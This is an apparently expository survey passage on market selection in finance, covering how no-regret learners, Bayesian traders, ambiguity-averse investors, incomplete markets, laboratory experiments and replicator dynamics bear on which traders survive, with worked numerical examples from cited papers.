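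This simulation doesn't test a learner who assumes no model, since the UCB trader also has a list of models, which includes the true probability of 0.7. It probably also exaggerates how long a mistaken Bayesian lasts. UCB spends many early periods trying out bad models, which is unnecessary in a market where everyone sees the state and can work out what each model would have earned. A trader using the add-½ rule would typically overtake the same Bayesian after about 30 periods.

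In two other simulations, the Bayesians' lists of models include the true one. In one, a Bayesian with three models trades against a Bayesian with the same three and a fourth, and both survive. Their shares settle at 57 and 43 percent, because the trader with three models gave the true model an initial weight of one third and the trader with four gave it one quarter. In the other simulation, a Bayesian trades against a UCB trader with the same three models, and the Bayesian takes over the market.

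### Two hybrid rules

A trader who doesn't know whether their list of models is right would like to have the Bayesian's constant regret if it is, but also some protection if it's wrong. Easley and colleagues propose two rules for this purpose.

Keeping a minimum weight on every model helps when the process changes. Suppose the chance of heads is 3/4 for 2,000 periods and then drops to 1/4, and the trader's list contains both values. By the time of the change, an ordinary Bayesian has so much evidence for 3/4 that outweighing it takes about another 2,000 periods. Until then they lose about 0.55 per period.

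Under the new rule, in period t the trader updates by Bayes' rule, adds 1/t² to the weight of every model, and rescales the weights to add up to one. After 2,000 periods, the weight on 1/4 is at least about one in eight million. Each new observation changes the weights multiplicatively, so the trader recovers from even this small weight in about 30 periods.

If the process never changes, regret stays below a constant with high probability, because the added weights shrink fast enough that the total regret they cause is finite. If the process changes n times among models on the list, regret is at most of order n log T, even against someone who knew the dates of the changes in advance. Some no-regret algorithms have a guarantee of the same order, so constant factors could still determine who survives. The slow updater in Massari's market also keeps some weight on every model, but with a pull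 that never fades, which helps when the truth lies between the models. The rule with shrinking weights does not protect against a truth that is not on the list.

**Switching when performance lags.** Under the second rule, the trader invests as a Bayesian but also tracks what a no-regret algorithm would have earned. If the Bayesian strategy falls behind by more than a threshold that grows slightly faster than √t, the trader switches permanently to the algorithm. When the truth is on the list, the probability of switching within T periods is at most 1/T, and expected regret stays bounded. For any process, the trader's regret exceeds the algorithm's by at most the threshold for period T plus the largest possible one-period loss.

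That second guarantee is weak. With a horizon of a million periods and at least 10 percent of wealth on each claim, the threshold is so high that the Bayesian who considers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 when the truth is 0.7 switches only after about 560,000 periods. By then, this trader has about 10⁻⁶⁸⁵⁰ of the wealth that the algorithm would have given them.

The trader can do better with a simpler rule, which is to divide their money equally between the Bayesian strategy and the no-regret algorithm at the start and never move any between them. They always have at least half of what they would have had using only the better strategy, so their regret is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 above the lower of the two strategies' regrets. This trader survives against a Bayesian with the same list of models, whether or not the list is right, and against a trader who uses the same algorithm. In effect, they have added the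 algorithm to their list of models, much as the imitator in Bottazzi and colleagues' market treats other traders as models.

### What the results assume

The benchmark is a fixed rule, which suits a process with fixed probabilities. Suppose instead that rain follows rain, and drought follows drought, 90 percent of the time. The best fixed rule is still an even split, so a no-regret learner may do no better than that. A trader who has noticed the pattern gains about 0.37 per period on the learner and has negative regret. The guarantee for "any sequence" does not protect the learner against a competitor who sees a pattern that fixed rules can't use.

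The traders also care only about the growth of log wealth. This assumption fits expected-utility traders with logarithmic utility and equal discount factors, who bet in proportion to their beliefs as Kelly's gambler does. Other traders might save more or less, and a difference in saving can outweigh a difference in regret.

Each trader takes prices as given. The formula for relative wealth holds without this assumption, but the choice of strategy depends on it, since a trader who owned most of the market might want to allow for their own effect on prices.

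The traders reinvest what they earn, so their profits compound. Easley and colleagues note that profits in auctions or retail pricing often add up instead, so a slow learner there may earn less than others without being driven out.

### Robustness without ambiguity aversion

No-regret learners have some protection against an unknown process, but they do not have ambiguity-averse preferences. A trader using the add-½ rule who bets on Ellsberg's Urn I for the first time puts half their money on red and half on black, and would do the same with Urn II, where the odds are known. They pay nothing extra for known odds or for insurance, and they make a single forecast at every date.

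*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) draws a similar distinction between robustness and ambiguity aversion. Nehring argues that the rational response to unknown probabilities is to look for a choice that one can defend under all the reasonable probabilities. He also argues that whether a choice is robust depends on the alternatives. Regret depends on the alternatives too, since it is measured against the other available choices.

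Some people's preferences do combine regret with a set of probabilities. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. Its options have these payoffs:

| Option | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back for more | 0 | 0 |
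| Check the box first | 5,001 | −4,999 |

If nothing is known about the odds, the maxmin rule recommends going back, because going back has the highest worst-case payoff. But going back forgoes 10,000 if only one cupcake is broken, and continuing loses 10,000 if ten are. Checking never falls more than 4,999 short of the best option, so a rule that minimizes the largest regret recommends checking. Regret here is the shortfall in utility from a single decision, whereas a no-regret trader's regret accumulates over many periods.

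The formula for relative wealth also applies to ambiguity-averse traders who save the same fraction of their wealth as everyone else. In da Silva's example with a fair coin and resources that double in the rich state, the maxmin trader always acts as if the poor state had probability 2/3, and loses 0.059 per period. Her regret is linear, so a trader using the add-½ rule would drive her out, even though neither was told the odds. This happens because the rival learns from the data while she keeps the same range of probabilities forever, so da Silva's result does not depend on the rival starting with better information.

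## Refusing to trade, missing markets and what experiments show

The theorems on market selection assume that traders can bet on every state and do so whenever prices differ from their beliefs. But an ambiguity-averse trader may refuse to bet, and many markets lack the claims needed to bet on every state. Either way, accurate beliefs matter less for survival, because a trader can lose wealth through a mistaken belief only by betting on it, and others can profit from the mistake only by taking the other side of the bet.

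### A range of prices without trade

Dow and Werlang (1992) showed in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* that an investor who dislikes unknown odds may neither buy nor sell an asset over a range of prices. Suppose an asset will be worth either 0 or 100. A maxmin investor who owns none of it thinks the chance of 100 is between 1/4 and 3/4, and she doesn't mind ordinary risk.

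If she buys, her worst case is a chance of 1/4, which makes the asset worth 25 on average. If she sells short, meaning she sells a borrowed unit that she must replace later, her worst case is a chance of 3/4, which makes it worth 75. So she buys only below 25 and sells short only above 75. At a price of 40, her worst-case expected loss is 15 from buying and 35 from selling short, so she doesn't trade. An expected-utility trader who puts the chance at one half would choose not to trade only if the price were exactly 50.

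Dow and Werlang described the investor with decision weights that needn't add up to one, rather than with a set of distributions. In this example she would give each outcome a weight of 1/4. The missing half reflects her aversion to uncertainty, and the range of prices at which she doesn't trade is 100 × 1/2 = 50 wide. If she were more averse, more weight would be missing and the range would be wider.

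Her trades depend heavily on what she already owns. If she starts with one unit, her worst case while she keeps it is that it pays off with a probability of only 1/4, because she loses if it turns out to be worthless. She therefore sells it at any price above 25, and then trades no further unless the price rises above 75. In the stock market, maxmin preferences make owners eager to sell, as well as keeping non-owners out.

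In Truman Bewley's model, people move away from the status quo only if the change looks better under every distribution they consider. Such an owner would keep the unit at any price up to 75. Wren (2026), in *Does the Market Anticipate?*, finds that this inertia adds to another reason for delay. It can be better to wait before betting against a wrong price when the truth about an event will come out on a known date.

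Smooth traders always trade at least a little. In an example equivalent to one in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022), a trader gives equal weight to chances of 1/4 and 3/4 and can buy or sell at most one unit. At a price of 45, an expected-utility trader who doesn't mind risk would buy the whole unit. A smooth trader buys about 0.4 units at one level of ambiguity aversion, and about 0.04 if she is ten times as ambiguity-averse.

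### What staying out does to wealth

Refusing to bet does not by itself reduce an investor's share of wealth if the economy has no aggregate risk. Suppose a fair coin decides the state, total resources are the same in both states, and other traders' mistakes have raised the price of a claim on heads to 0.55 of the price of a sure unit. A maxmin investor who thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7 buys equal numbers of claims on heads and tails, so she owns a proportional slice of the whole market. If she saves the same fraction of her wealth as everyone else, her share of the total stays constant.

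At these prices, a trader with logarithmic utility who believes that heads has probability 0.6 loses about 1.5 percent per period relative to her, while one who knows that the coin is fair gains about 0.5 percent. She is like someone who buys an index fund because they can't pick shares. The informed trader does better than she does, but he profits from the people who bet against him rather than from her.

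With aggregate risk, a trader who holds a riskless portfolio no longer holds a share of the market. Other traders bear her part of the risk and earn a premium for it. Kwon and Larsen (2025), in *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities*, studied an extreme case in which one trader can hold only a riskless account, while the other can also hold the stock. If the two are equally patient and have the same relative risk aversion, the trader who cannot hold the stock vanishes.

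She falls behind more slowly when more people share the risk. With logarithmic utility, the logarithm of the stockholder's wealth grows faster than hers by σ²/(2y²) per year, where σ is the volatility of total resources and y is the stockholder's share of consumption. With σ at 3.6 percent, as in US data, the gap in growth rates is 6.5 percent a year when the stockholder consumes a tenth of the total, 0.26 percent when he consumes half, and 0.065 percent when he consumes nearly everything. At the lowest of these rates, her relative wealth takes more than 1,000 years to halve.

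A little extra patience is enough to save her. Let γ be the traders' relative risk aversion, which Kwon and Larsen assume is below 1. Under some further conditions, both traders survive if her annual rate of time preference (the rate at which she discounts future utility) is lower than the stockholder's by between

γ²σ²/2 and γσ²/2

With γ at one half, her rate must be between 0.016 and 0.032 percentage points lower than his, for instance 1.98 percent a year when his is 2 percent. The stockholder also survives, because the premium becomes enormous when a trader with very little wealth has to hold all the stock. Kwon and Larsen add that two equally patient traders can both survive if they differ in risk aversion and the economy's growth and volatility meet a further condition.

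These traders can't buy stock at any price, whereas an ambiguity-averse investor chooses not to. If enough people stayed out of the market, the price would fall below the bottom of her range and she would buy. Staying out therefore probably costs her less than the model implies, at least when the gap is widest.

### Orders placed before the price is known

Dow and Werlang's investor knows the price when she decides. Greinecker and Kuzmics considered an investor who must submit a limit order before she knows the price, stating how much she will buy or sell at each possible price. They found that her order could have come from an expected-utility trader with the same attitude to risk.

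To see why, suppose the price of the asset from the earlier example is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, whatever the asset turns out to be worth. The investor could submit an order that matches what she would do if she knew the price, buying one unit below 25, selling one above 75 and otherwise doing nothing. This order earns her 18.75 on average. She could instead buy one unit at any price below 50 and sell one at any price above it.

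Compared with the copying order, the cut-off order buys an extra unit when the price is between 25 and 50, and sells an extra unit when it is between 50 and 75. Each happens a quarter of the time. The extra purchases cost 37.5 on average and the extra sales bring in 62.5. The unknown value of the asset cancels out because the investor is equally likely to buy or sell the extra unit. The cut-off order therefore earns 25 on average, 6.25 more than the copying order, whether the asset is worth 0 or 100. Any investor, maxmin or not, would prefer it.

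The random price removes ambiguity, just as tossing a coin to choose which color to bet on does in Ellsberg's urn. Greinecker and Kuzmics proved that this also holds when the trader is risk averse, unsure how prices and values are related, or both. Their result covers every model of ambiguity aversion in which people never choose an order if another would be better under every distribution they consider. If the trader's set of distributions is closed and convex, some distribution in it explains her order.

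However, she won't want to stick to her plan. If the price is 40, the order commits her to buying, but buying now has a worst-case expected loss of 15, so she would cancel the order if she could. Greinecker and Kuzmics therefore describe limit orders as a way for ambiguity-averse traders to commit themselves. A trader who kept to her original plan without such a device would behave like an expected-utility trader. Greinecker and Kuzmics also consider a trader who applies the maxmin rule separately at every price and never trades. An expected-utility trader who thought that prices always equal expected values could also choose never to trade.

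Market selection therefore can't favour precise beliefs as such, because it affects traders only through what they do. Someone with a wide range of probabilities who commits to limit orders trades as if she had a single precise belief, and selection depends on how accurate that belief is. In the example, she acts as if the chance of 100 were one half and earns 25 whatever the true chance is. A risk-neutral trader who is sure the chance is 0.7 earns 29 if she is right, but only 13 if the true chance is 0.3. Even if the surviving traders in some market all behaved as though they had exact probabilities, we couldn't conclude that any of them did.

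The result concerns a single decision about how much of an asset to hold. It doesn't cover how much a trader saves from one period to the next, so it doesn't rule out the extra saving that lets Guerdjikova and Sciubba's traders survive.

### When traders can't bet on everything

Blume and Easley found that traders' attitudes to risk can affect their survival if markets are incomplete. Later work showed that correct beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for survival.

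Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, explain why correct beliefs aren't necessary for survival when markets are incomplete. With complete markets, a trader's consumption and the prices of all the claims reveal her beliefs exactly, because there is one equation for each state. With fewer assets than states, there are too few equations, so many beliefs fit the same behavior. If a trader with correct beliefs survives, a trader with certain wrong beliefs would have made the same trades and survived too.

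When markets are missing, a trader can survive despite being both wrong and more impatient than others. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility each earn 1.1 in good years and 0.9 in bad years, which are equally likely, and the only asset is a riskless bond. Alice knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95. Bella has a discount factor of 0.93 and believes that the probability of a good year is about 0.39. Bella's impatience makes her less keen to save, but her pessimism makes her more keen, and the two effects cancel. Both traders value the bond equally, so they never trade. Each consumes her own income forever, and both survive.

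If Alice and Bella could trade claims on good and bad years, Bella's share of consumption would shrink toward zero. Her survival index would be about 0.045 lower than Alice's, so her consumption relative to Alice's would halve about every 15 years. Adding one asset, such as a stock that pays more in good years, would complete the market. Bella's wrong beliefs also affect prices while the market stays incomplete. If she learned the true odds, she would value the bond less than Alice does and start to borrow, which would change the bond's price.

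Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, show that correct beliefs aren't sufficient for survival either. In their example, two traders know the true probabilities, are equally patient and can trade only one asset. One has a risky income forever. The other has logarithmic utility and resources only at the start, so has to live off savings. For some asset payoffs, the trader without an income vanishes with probability one.

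The mechanism is easiest to follow with a riskless bond. Suppose a worker with a relative risk aversion of 2 earns 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, while a retired investor has savings but no income. The worker values bonds as protection against bad years as well as for their interest, which pushes bond prices up and interest rates down. Once the investor owns little, bond prices are on average about 2 percent above the level that would keep the investor's consumption steady. The investor's consumption therefore shrinks by about 2 percent per period and halves every 35 periods.

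Even if the investor were slightly more patient than the worker, with a discount factor of, say, 0.96 against 0.95, the investor would still lose wealth relative to the worker. With complete markets, the investor could sell the worker insurance against bad years, and the premiums would make up for the low interest.

Beker and Chattopadhyay's proof uses the ratio of the worker's marginal utility to the investor's. In a complete market, this ratio stays constant when the two traders have equal beliefs and patience. In the paper's example, it is multiplied each period by a random factor that averages one. The product of such factors tends to zero. For example, if the factor is either 1.1 or 0.9, one of each multiplies the ratio by 0.99. Because resources are bounded, the investor's consumption then goes to zero too. The same arithmetic ruins Kelly's gambler when bets are too large, but the investor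 here cannot adjust the bet.

A steady income usually prevents this. Beker and Chattopadhyay proved that if incomes follow a Markov chain with finitely many states, then apart from a few special patterns of income, a trader whose income is always positive almost never vanishes, whatever their beliefs and discount factor. In a complete market, an impatient or mistaken trader can sell claims on all their future income and eventually have nothing left to consume. With only a bond, limits on debt prevent that. Most people can't sell their future wages, which may be a better reason than anything about their beliefs to expect mistaken people to keep some influence. It is also possible that nobody is eliminated but each trader's consumption repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero.

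Economists disagree about what drives these results. In an example by Blume and Easley, a trader with wrong beliefs drives out a trader with correct ones by saving more, and they concluded that the effect of beliefs on saving is the key. Beker and Chattopadhyay reply that all the traders in their main theorem about vanishing have correct beliefs, so the missing markets must be responsible. The two explanations are more closely related than they seem. In the bond example, the investor vanishes because the worker's wish to save lowers the interest rate, and that wish is so strong only because the worker can't buy insurance.

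Pessimism hurts a trader in a complete market because it leads her to overpay for bets on bad states. If the only asset is a bond, pessimism leads her to save more. Suppose a maxmin worker has the same income as Alice, logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, and thinks the chance of a bad year is between 1/3 and 2/3. She acts on 2/3, which makes a bond worth about 3.3 percent more to her than to Alice, so she saves as if she knew the odds and had a discount factor of about 0.98. If the two could trade only bonds, she would start by lending to Alice. No theorem yet covers maxmin traders in such a market, but the usual reason for expecting them to vanish doesn't apply there.

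### How cautious traders affect prices in the laboratory

Investors who refuse to hold an ambiguous position can still affect its price, because somebody else has to hold what they refuse. Imagine a market with 100 claims on a black ball and 200 on a yellow one, where the chance of each color is unknown and the two chances add up to one. If everyone has logarithmic utility and thinks the colors are equally likely, a black claim costs twice as much as a yellow one, because black claims are scarcer.

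Suppose that half of the traders, with half of the wealth, are maxmin traders who think the chance of black is between 0.2 and 0.8. They insist on holding equal numbers of black and yellow claims, so the others have to hold all the extra yellow ones. A black claim then costs about 3.6 times as much as a yellow one. The maxmin traders have no exposure to the ambiguity, but they greatly affect its price. If the colors are in fact equally likely, avoiding the ambiguity typically makes them lose about 17 percent of their wealth in each round, relative to the other traders.

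Peter Bossaerts, Paolo Ghirardato, Serena Guarnaschelli and William Zame tested this idea in an experiment published in 2010. Subjects traded bonds and claims on the color of a ball drawn from an urn like Ellsberg's, in which some colors had unknown odds. As the theory predicts, some subjects refused to hold unbalanced amounts of the ambiguous claims. The ranking of prices relative to probabilities also differed from what economists would expect if everybody knew the odds. Bossaerts and his co-authors concluded that ambiguity-averse investors affect prices even when they bear no ambiguity, because they change how much of it other investors have to bear.

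In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Price Formation and Trading Behavior*, Li, Ockenfels and Wilde (2021) compared markets with known and unknown odds more directly. They recruited 98 people at Goethe University Frankfurt, most of them students, and divided them into 14 markets of seven. Everyone traded an asset that paid out only if a ball drawn from an urn was white. The urn always held 40 white balls and 60 black ones. The traders in four of the markets knew this, while those in the other ten knew only that there were 100 balls.

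Each market ran for 15 two-minute periods. Traders began with five units of the asset and 2,000 units of laboratory money. They could post offers to buy or sell, or accept other traders' offers, but they couldn't borrow or sell short. After each period the experimenters drew a ball and announced its color, so traders with an unknown urn could gradually learn about it. Li and colleagues matched each of the four markets with known odds to a different ambiguous market by using the same sequence of draws in both.

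All prices are expressed as the price of a single payment of either 100 or nothing. After statistical adjustment, prices were 12.3 points lower in the ambiguous markets, and 16.3 points lower in the matched pairs alone. Traders made 2.5 to 2.8 fewer trades per period. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, as a percentage of the price, was six to seven points wider. Price volatility was about the same.

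The effect on prices is less certain than it appears from these figures. The raw medians differed by only about 5 points. The 12.3-point figure comes from adjusting for how much the subjects should have valued the asset, given separate estimates of their beliefs and their attitudes to risk and ambiguity. It is therefore a discount beyond what those attitudes explain. Also, only four markets had known odds, so one unusual group could have made a large difference.

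The wider gap between offers is consistent with Dow and Werlang's range of prices at which a trader neither buys nor sells, but it doesn't prove that individual traders had such ranges. Offers can also be far apart because people disagree about what the asset is worth, and they can disagree more when nobody knows the odds. The low prices can be explained even if nobody refused to trade. Everyone started with five units, so maxmin owners want to sell, and the price has to fall until somebody is willing to hold their units.

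The results also do not contradict Greinecker and Kuzmics, although the subjects traded by posting offers at stated prices. Subjects could withdraw an offer and post another after seeing how the market moved, so their offers committed them to little. Even with full commitment, an ambiguity-averse trader could behave like an expected-utility trader with pessimistic beliefs, which would lower prices.

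Evidence from real markets is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which German retail investors traded more when a measure of ambiguity rose. The measure was based on how much share-price volatility fluctuates. In the Frankfurt markets, a similar measure had no visible relation to how uncertain the subjects were about the urn. That comparison used only 30 data points, but it is a reason to doubt that the retail investors were reacting to ambiguity.

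### Why short sessions can't show who survives

These experiments show that cautious traders can affect prices while they still have money, but not whether they would keep it. In some of the Frankfurt markets, everyone's holdings were reset to the starting amounts after each period, so nobody could gain influence by accumulating wealth. In the others, holdings carried over, but only for 15 draws.

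Fifteen draws are far too few to show whether the market selects against maxmin traders. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility could bet freely on the urn, and one knew that the chance of white was 0.4 while the other believed it was 0.3. The mistaken trader would come out ahead whenever five or fewer of the 15 balls were white, which happens about 40 percent of the time. Maxmin traders often lose wealth much more slowly, over hundreds or thousands of periods, so luck would hide their losses almost completely in 15 draws.

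Subjects also couldn't choose how much to save. They received their money only at the end, so no one could make up for poor bets by consuming less, which is how the ambiguity-averse traders in Guerdjikova and Sciubba's market drive out their rivals. Even a much longer version of the same experiment could therefore test only whether caution leads to worse bets. To test survival, experimenters would have to let subjects decide in each period how much to consume and how much to reinvest, and follow them through hundreds of draws.

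## Selection by imitation: when investors copy the more successful type

Traders can gain influence by accumulating wealth, as in the previous sections, but also when new investors copy the type of investor who has recently done well. Eichberger and Guerdjikova found in *Do Markets Prove Pessimists Right?* (2018) that this imitation can leave a market with only ambiguity-averse investors, even if many of the original investors forecast correctly. The result depends on how investors measure success.

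### Replicator dynamics

The usual model of imitation is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in mathematical biology in 1978. A type's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average:

new share = old share × (type's payoff / average payoff)

If a fifth of investors belong to a type that earned 10 percent more than average, that type's share rises to 22 percent.

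Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2017) consider investors who live for two periods, investing all their income when young and consuming the proceeds when old. A type's payoff is the return on its portfolio, and the average payoff is the return on the whole market. As evidence that attitudes respond to results, they cite Malmendier and Nagel (2011), who found that people who had experienced low stock returns in the Great Depression took fewer financial risks and were more pessimistic about stocks. The proofs are in Eichberger and Guerdjikova's working paper of the same title.

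Blume and Easley doubt that the replicator dynamics describes how investors learn from each other. They think economists often choose it out of habit, and that it matches imitation only under unlikely assumptions about what people can observe. They expect imitation to matter most where trading is slow, as in a small town's housing market. In large financial markets, wealth probably moves between investors faster than investors change their methods.

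The formula also describes how wealth shares change among long-lived investors who all save the same fraction of their wealth, and this interpretation avoids the objection. Here, no investor can gain an advantage by saving more than the others, unlike in Guerdjikova and Sciubba's market.

### Optimists, pessimists and Bayesians

Investors can buy a bond, which pays a fixed amount r each period, and a risky asset, whose dividend δ varies randomly. There is one unit of each asset, and young investors have one unit of income in total, so the two prices always add up to one. For example, if the bond pays 0.5 and the risky asset pays 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, both assets have a fundamental value of 0.5, the price at which their expected returns are equal.

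Nobody knows the odds or future prices, so investors forecast from past data. In this model, Bayesians expect the average of the prices and dividends they remember. Optimists give this average a weight of 1 − γ and the best case a weight of γ, while pessimists give the weight γ to the worst case instead. A pessimist is a maxmin trader, and γ measures ambiguity. The ambiguity is persistent if γ stays positive however much data investors have. Eichberger and Guerdjikova find this plausible because investors can't learn from prices and dividends how the mix of types will change.

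All the investors are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average returns, so they put everything into whichever asset they expect to return more, unless they expect equal returns. Optimists usually hold only the risky asset and pessimists only bonds. If all the investors are Bayesians who remember the whole past, the price of the risky asset converges to 0.5.

### Why a correct price favors pessimists

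At that price, pessimists earn the same average return as everyone else, but their expected share of the population still rises. The table shows how much an investor gets back per unit invested if both prices stay at 0.5.

| Portfolio | Low dividend | High dividend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Risky asset only | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Whole market | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
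| Bonds relative to the market | 1.111 | 0.909 | 1.010 |
| Risky asset relative to the market | 0.889 | 1.091 | 0.990 |

A pessimist who holds only bonds gets 0.2 more than the market's 1.8 after a low dividend and 0.2 less than the market's 2.2 after a high one. Because 0.2 is a larger fraction of 1.8 than of 2.2, the pessimists' share rises by 1 percent on average. The optimists' share falls by 1 percent for the same reason.

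The expected shares of all types stay constant only if the price of the risky asset stays at

E[δ/(1 + δ + r)] / E[(δ + r)/(1 + δ + r)]

which is 0.490 in the example. At any higher constant price, types that hold less of the risky asset than the market does gain share on average.

A market of Bayesians with the price at fundamental value is therefore unstable, because a few pessimists who enter it will tend to multiply. Eichberger and Guerdjikova proved that if everyone remembers the whole past, the pessimists' share converges to one with probability one. The result requires that ambiguity be small but persistent, and that the price in a market of only pessimists be above the critical value. If no pessimists are present at the start, Bayesians drive out the optimists.

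Suppose pessimists give a 1 percent weight to a worst case in which the risky asset pays 0.3, its price falls to 0.2, and the bond's price falls to 0.4. This ambiguity is small enough for the theorem to apply. The risky asset's price then converges to 0.498. Once pessimists set the price, the combined share of the other types typically halves about every 100 periods, which is slow given that people in the model live for two periods.

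Pessimists can also be too pessimistic to take over. If they gave the worst case a weight of more than about 5 percent, the price in a market of only pessimists would be below 0.490, and a few Bayesians or optimists entering that market would gain share on average. So a stable market of pessimists can undervalue the risky asset by at most about 2 percent in this example. The gap could be larger with more variable dividends.

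### The payoff measure behind the result

The pessimists take over even though they don't earn more on average. At a price of 0.498, Bayesians hold only the risky asset and get back an average of 2.004 per unit invested. Pessimists, who by then own nearly the whole market, get about 2.000. The Bayesians do better by the standard all these investors care about, but their share shrinks because the replicator dynamics compares each return with the market's return in the same period.

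If new investors compared long-run average returns instead, no type would have an advantage when the price equals fundamental value, because both assets then have the same expected return. Once pessimism had lowered the price, optimists and Bayesians would look more successful than pessimists, so new investors would be less likely to become pessimists.

At the critical price of 0.490, the market portfolio also satisfies Kelly's rule for gamblers, since the logarithm of its value grows fastest on average. Bayesians with logarithmic utility would therefore set this price. Risk-neutral Bayesians pay more for the risky asset and take too much risk for long-run growth, and mild pessimism partly corrects this. If the Bayesians had logarithmic utility, they would hold the Kelly portfolio, and pessimists would have no such mistake to exploit. The theorem therefore shows that ambiguity aversion can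 make up for a lack of risk aversion, but not that pessimism is an advantage in general.

### When investors remember only one period

If investors remember only the last period, the price never settles down. Bayesians then offer

(last price + last dividend) / (1 + last dividend + r)

for the risky asset. In the example, a price of 0.5 is followed by 0.545 after a high dividend and 0.444 after a low one. Eichberger and Guerdjikova proved that if all three types are present, Bayesians set the price in every period from some date on.

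The Bayesians' offer equals the risky asset's share of everything investors received last period. Optimists who hold only the risky asset can't have received more than that share, so they can't push the price above the Bayesians' offer on their own. Pessimists who hold only bonds can't have received more than the remaining share, so they can't push the price below the offer.

The average price is exactly the critical value of 0.490, below the fundamental value of 0.5, even though the Bayesians are not pessimistic. The price fluctuates because they react to the latest dividend.

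Eichberger and Guerdjikova say that optimists and pessimists can survive in this market, and their formulas imply that both types survive indefinitely. Once Bayesians set the price, the other two types no longer affect it, but each generation of optimists owns the same fraction of the risky asset as the generation it copied. If optimists make up 20 percent of investors when the price is 0.5, they own 40 percent of the risky asset, and their successors will too. Pessimists likewise keep a constant fraction of the bonds.

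This result depends on a coincidence, because Bayesians with such a short memory judge assets by the same returns that determine which types investors copy. Eichberger and Guerdjikova don't expect it to hold for longer finite memories. Without Bayesians, the market can alternate forever between optimistic and pessimistic periods. A run of high dividends increases the number of optimists until they set the price, and a run of low dividends does the same for pessimists.

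### Why bold traders gain in other models

Optimists do much better in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), a draft of the 1990 article on noise traders. Investors again live for two periods, and two assets pay the same certain dividend. One has a fixed price, but the other's price depends on the changing moods of noise traders. Well-informed investors who buy the second asset when it is cheap may have to sell it when noise traders are even gloomier. Because these investors are risk averse, they hold less of it, and its price falls until it offers a premium. Noise traders who are bullish on average hold more of this asset and can therefore earn a higher average return, as a reward for bearing a risk that they create.

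De Long and colleagues then let new investors copy whichever strategy earned more, with the number who switch proportional to the difference in returns. If dividends are certain, noise traders multiply when they are already common enough. Otherwise they tend to disappear, because prices are so stable when noise traders are rare that well-informed investors bet heavily against them. If dividends are also risky, these bets remain limited, and noise traders who are bullish on average keep a share of the market even when imitation is very slow.

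Boldness helps in the noise-trader model but hurts in Eichberger and Guerdjikova's market for two reasons. First, risk-averse investors in the noise-trader model demand a premium for holding the risky asset, which raises bold investors' average return. Investors in Eichberger and Guerdjikova's market are risk-neutral and demand no premium, so with long memory, bold investors earn only the small extra return that comes from pessimists lowering the price. Second, new investors in the noise-trader model respond only to the difference in returns and don't penalize variability. When De Long and colleagues instead let people copy the strategy that gave its users more utility, the noise traders' share fell toward zero, because well-informed investors choose the portfolio with the highest true expected utility.

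But learning from utility doesn't always remove inaccurate beliefs. *Evolutionary beliefs and financial markets* describes a process in which beliefs spread if they lead to higher utility. The process converges to an equilibrium of a game in which investors in effect choose their beliefs strategically, and both optimists and pessimists remain.

Bold traders can also gain without imitators if their own wealth grows. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied noise traders who misjudge the variance of returns and don't affect prices. These traders can come to own most of the wealth with probability close to one, even though they take excessive risk and consume more.

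Kelly's rule helps explain how this can happen. Suppose stocks return 6 percentage points a year more than bonds, with a standard deviation of 18 percent. A well-informed investor with a relative risk aversion of 4 puts about 46 percent of their wealth in stocks, far less than the 185 percent that would maximize long-run growth. An equally risk-averse investor who thinks the variance is half its true size puts in 93 percent. Before consumption, the mistaken investor's wealth grows about 1.7 percentage points a year faster.

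Overconfidence thus helps very risk-averse investors, and pessimism helps risk-neutral ones, because each error moves them closer to the Kelly portfolio. But this calculation takes prices as given and ignores the saving that lets accurate, equally patient investors survive in the standard market.

### Types that depend on each other

Two types can also coexist if each does better when the other is common. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, applied the replicator dynamics to disciplined traders and traders who follow emotions or rules of thumb. If x is the share of disciplined traders, the payoffs are

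disciplined: a + b(1 − x) − κ_R

undisciplined: c + dx − κ_N

Here a and c are basic payoffs, and κ_R and κ_N are the costs of each way of trading. Disciplined traders profit from other people's mistakes, so b is positive. Undisciplined traders benefit from disciplined ones, who keep prices reasonable and are ready to trade, so d is positive too.

In Zhang's example, a, b and c are 1, d is 0.6, and disciplined trading costs 0.4 more than undisciplined trading. The share of disciplined traders converges to 37.5 percent from any mixed starting point. If algorithms and AI removed the extra cost, that share would rise to 62.5 percent. Undisciplined traders would disappear only if disciplined trading cost at least 0.6 less than undisciplined trading.

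If b + d is negative, the market can have a tipping point instead, and whichever type starts above it takes over. Zhang suggests this could happen if many traders used similar data and models and so all reacted at once.

The model shows that coexistence is possible, but it doesn't establish that real traders depend on each other in this way. Zhang assumes the payoffs directly and leaves price formation to future work. The older argument about market selection was over whether undisciplined traders gain anything from disciplined ones or only lose money to them.

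### Safety in different choices

A type can also outlast better decision-makers because its members don't all make the same choice. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, imagines two ferries, one well maintained and the other leaking. Rational passengers all board the sound one, so if it sinks, they all drown. Irrational passengers split between the two, so some survive if either ferry arrives.

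In Kuhle's model, option A is right with probability P in each period, and option B is right otherwise. Anyone who chooses wrongly is eliminated. If P is 0.9, a type whose members always choose A has a 35 percent chance of lasting 10 periods and a 0.5 percent chance of lasting 50. If the members instead each choose A with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, a few of them always survive.

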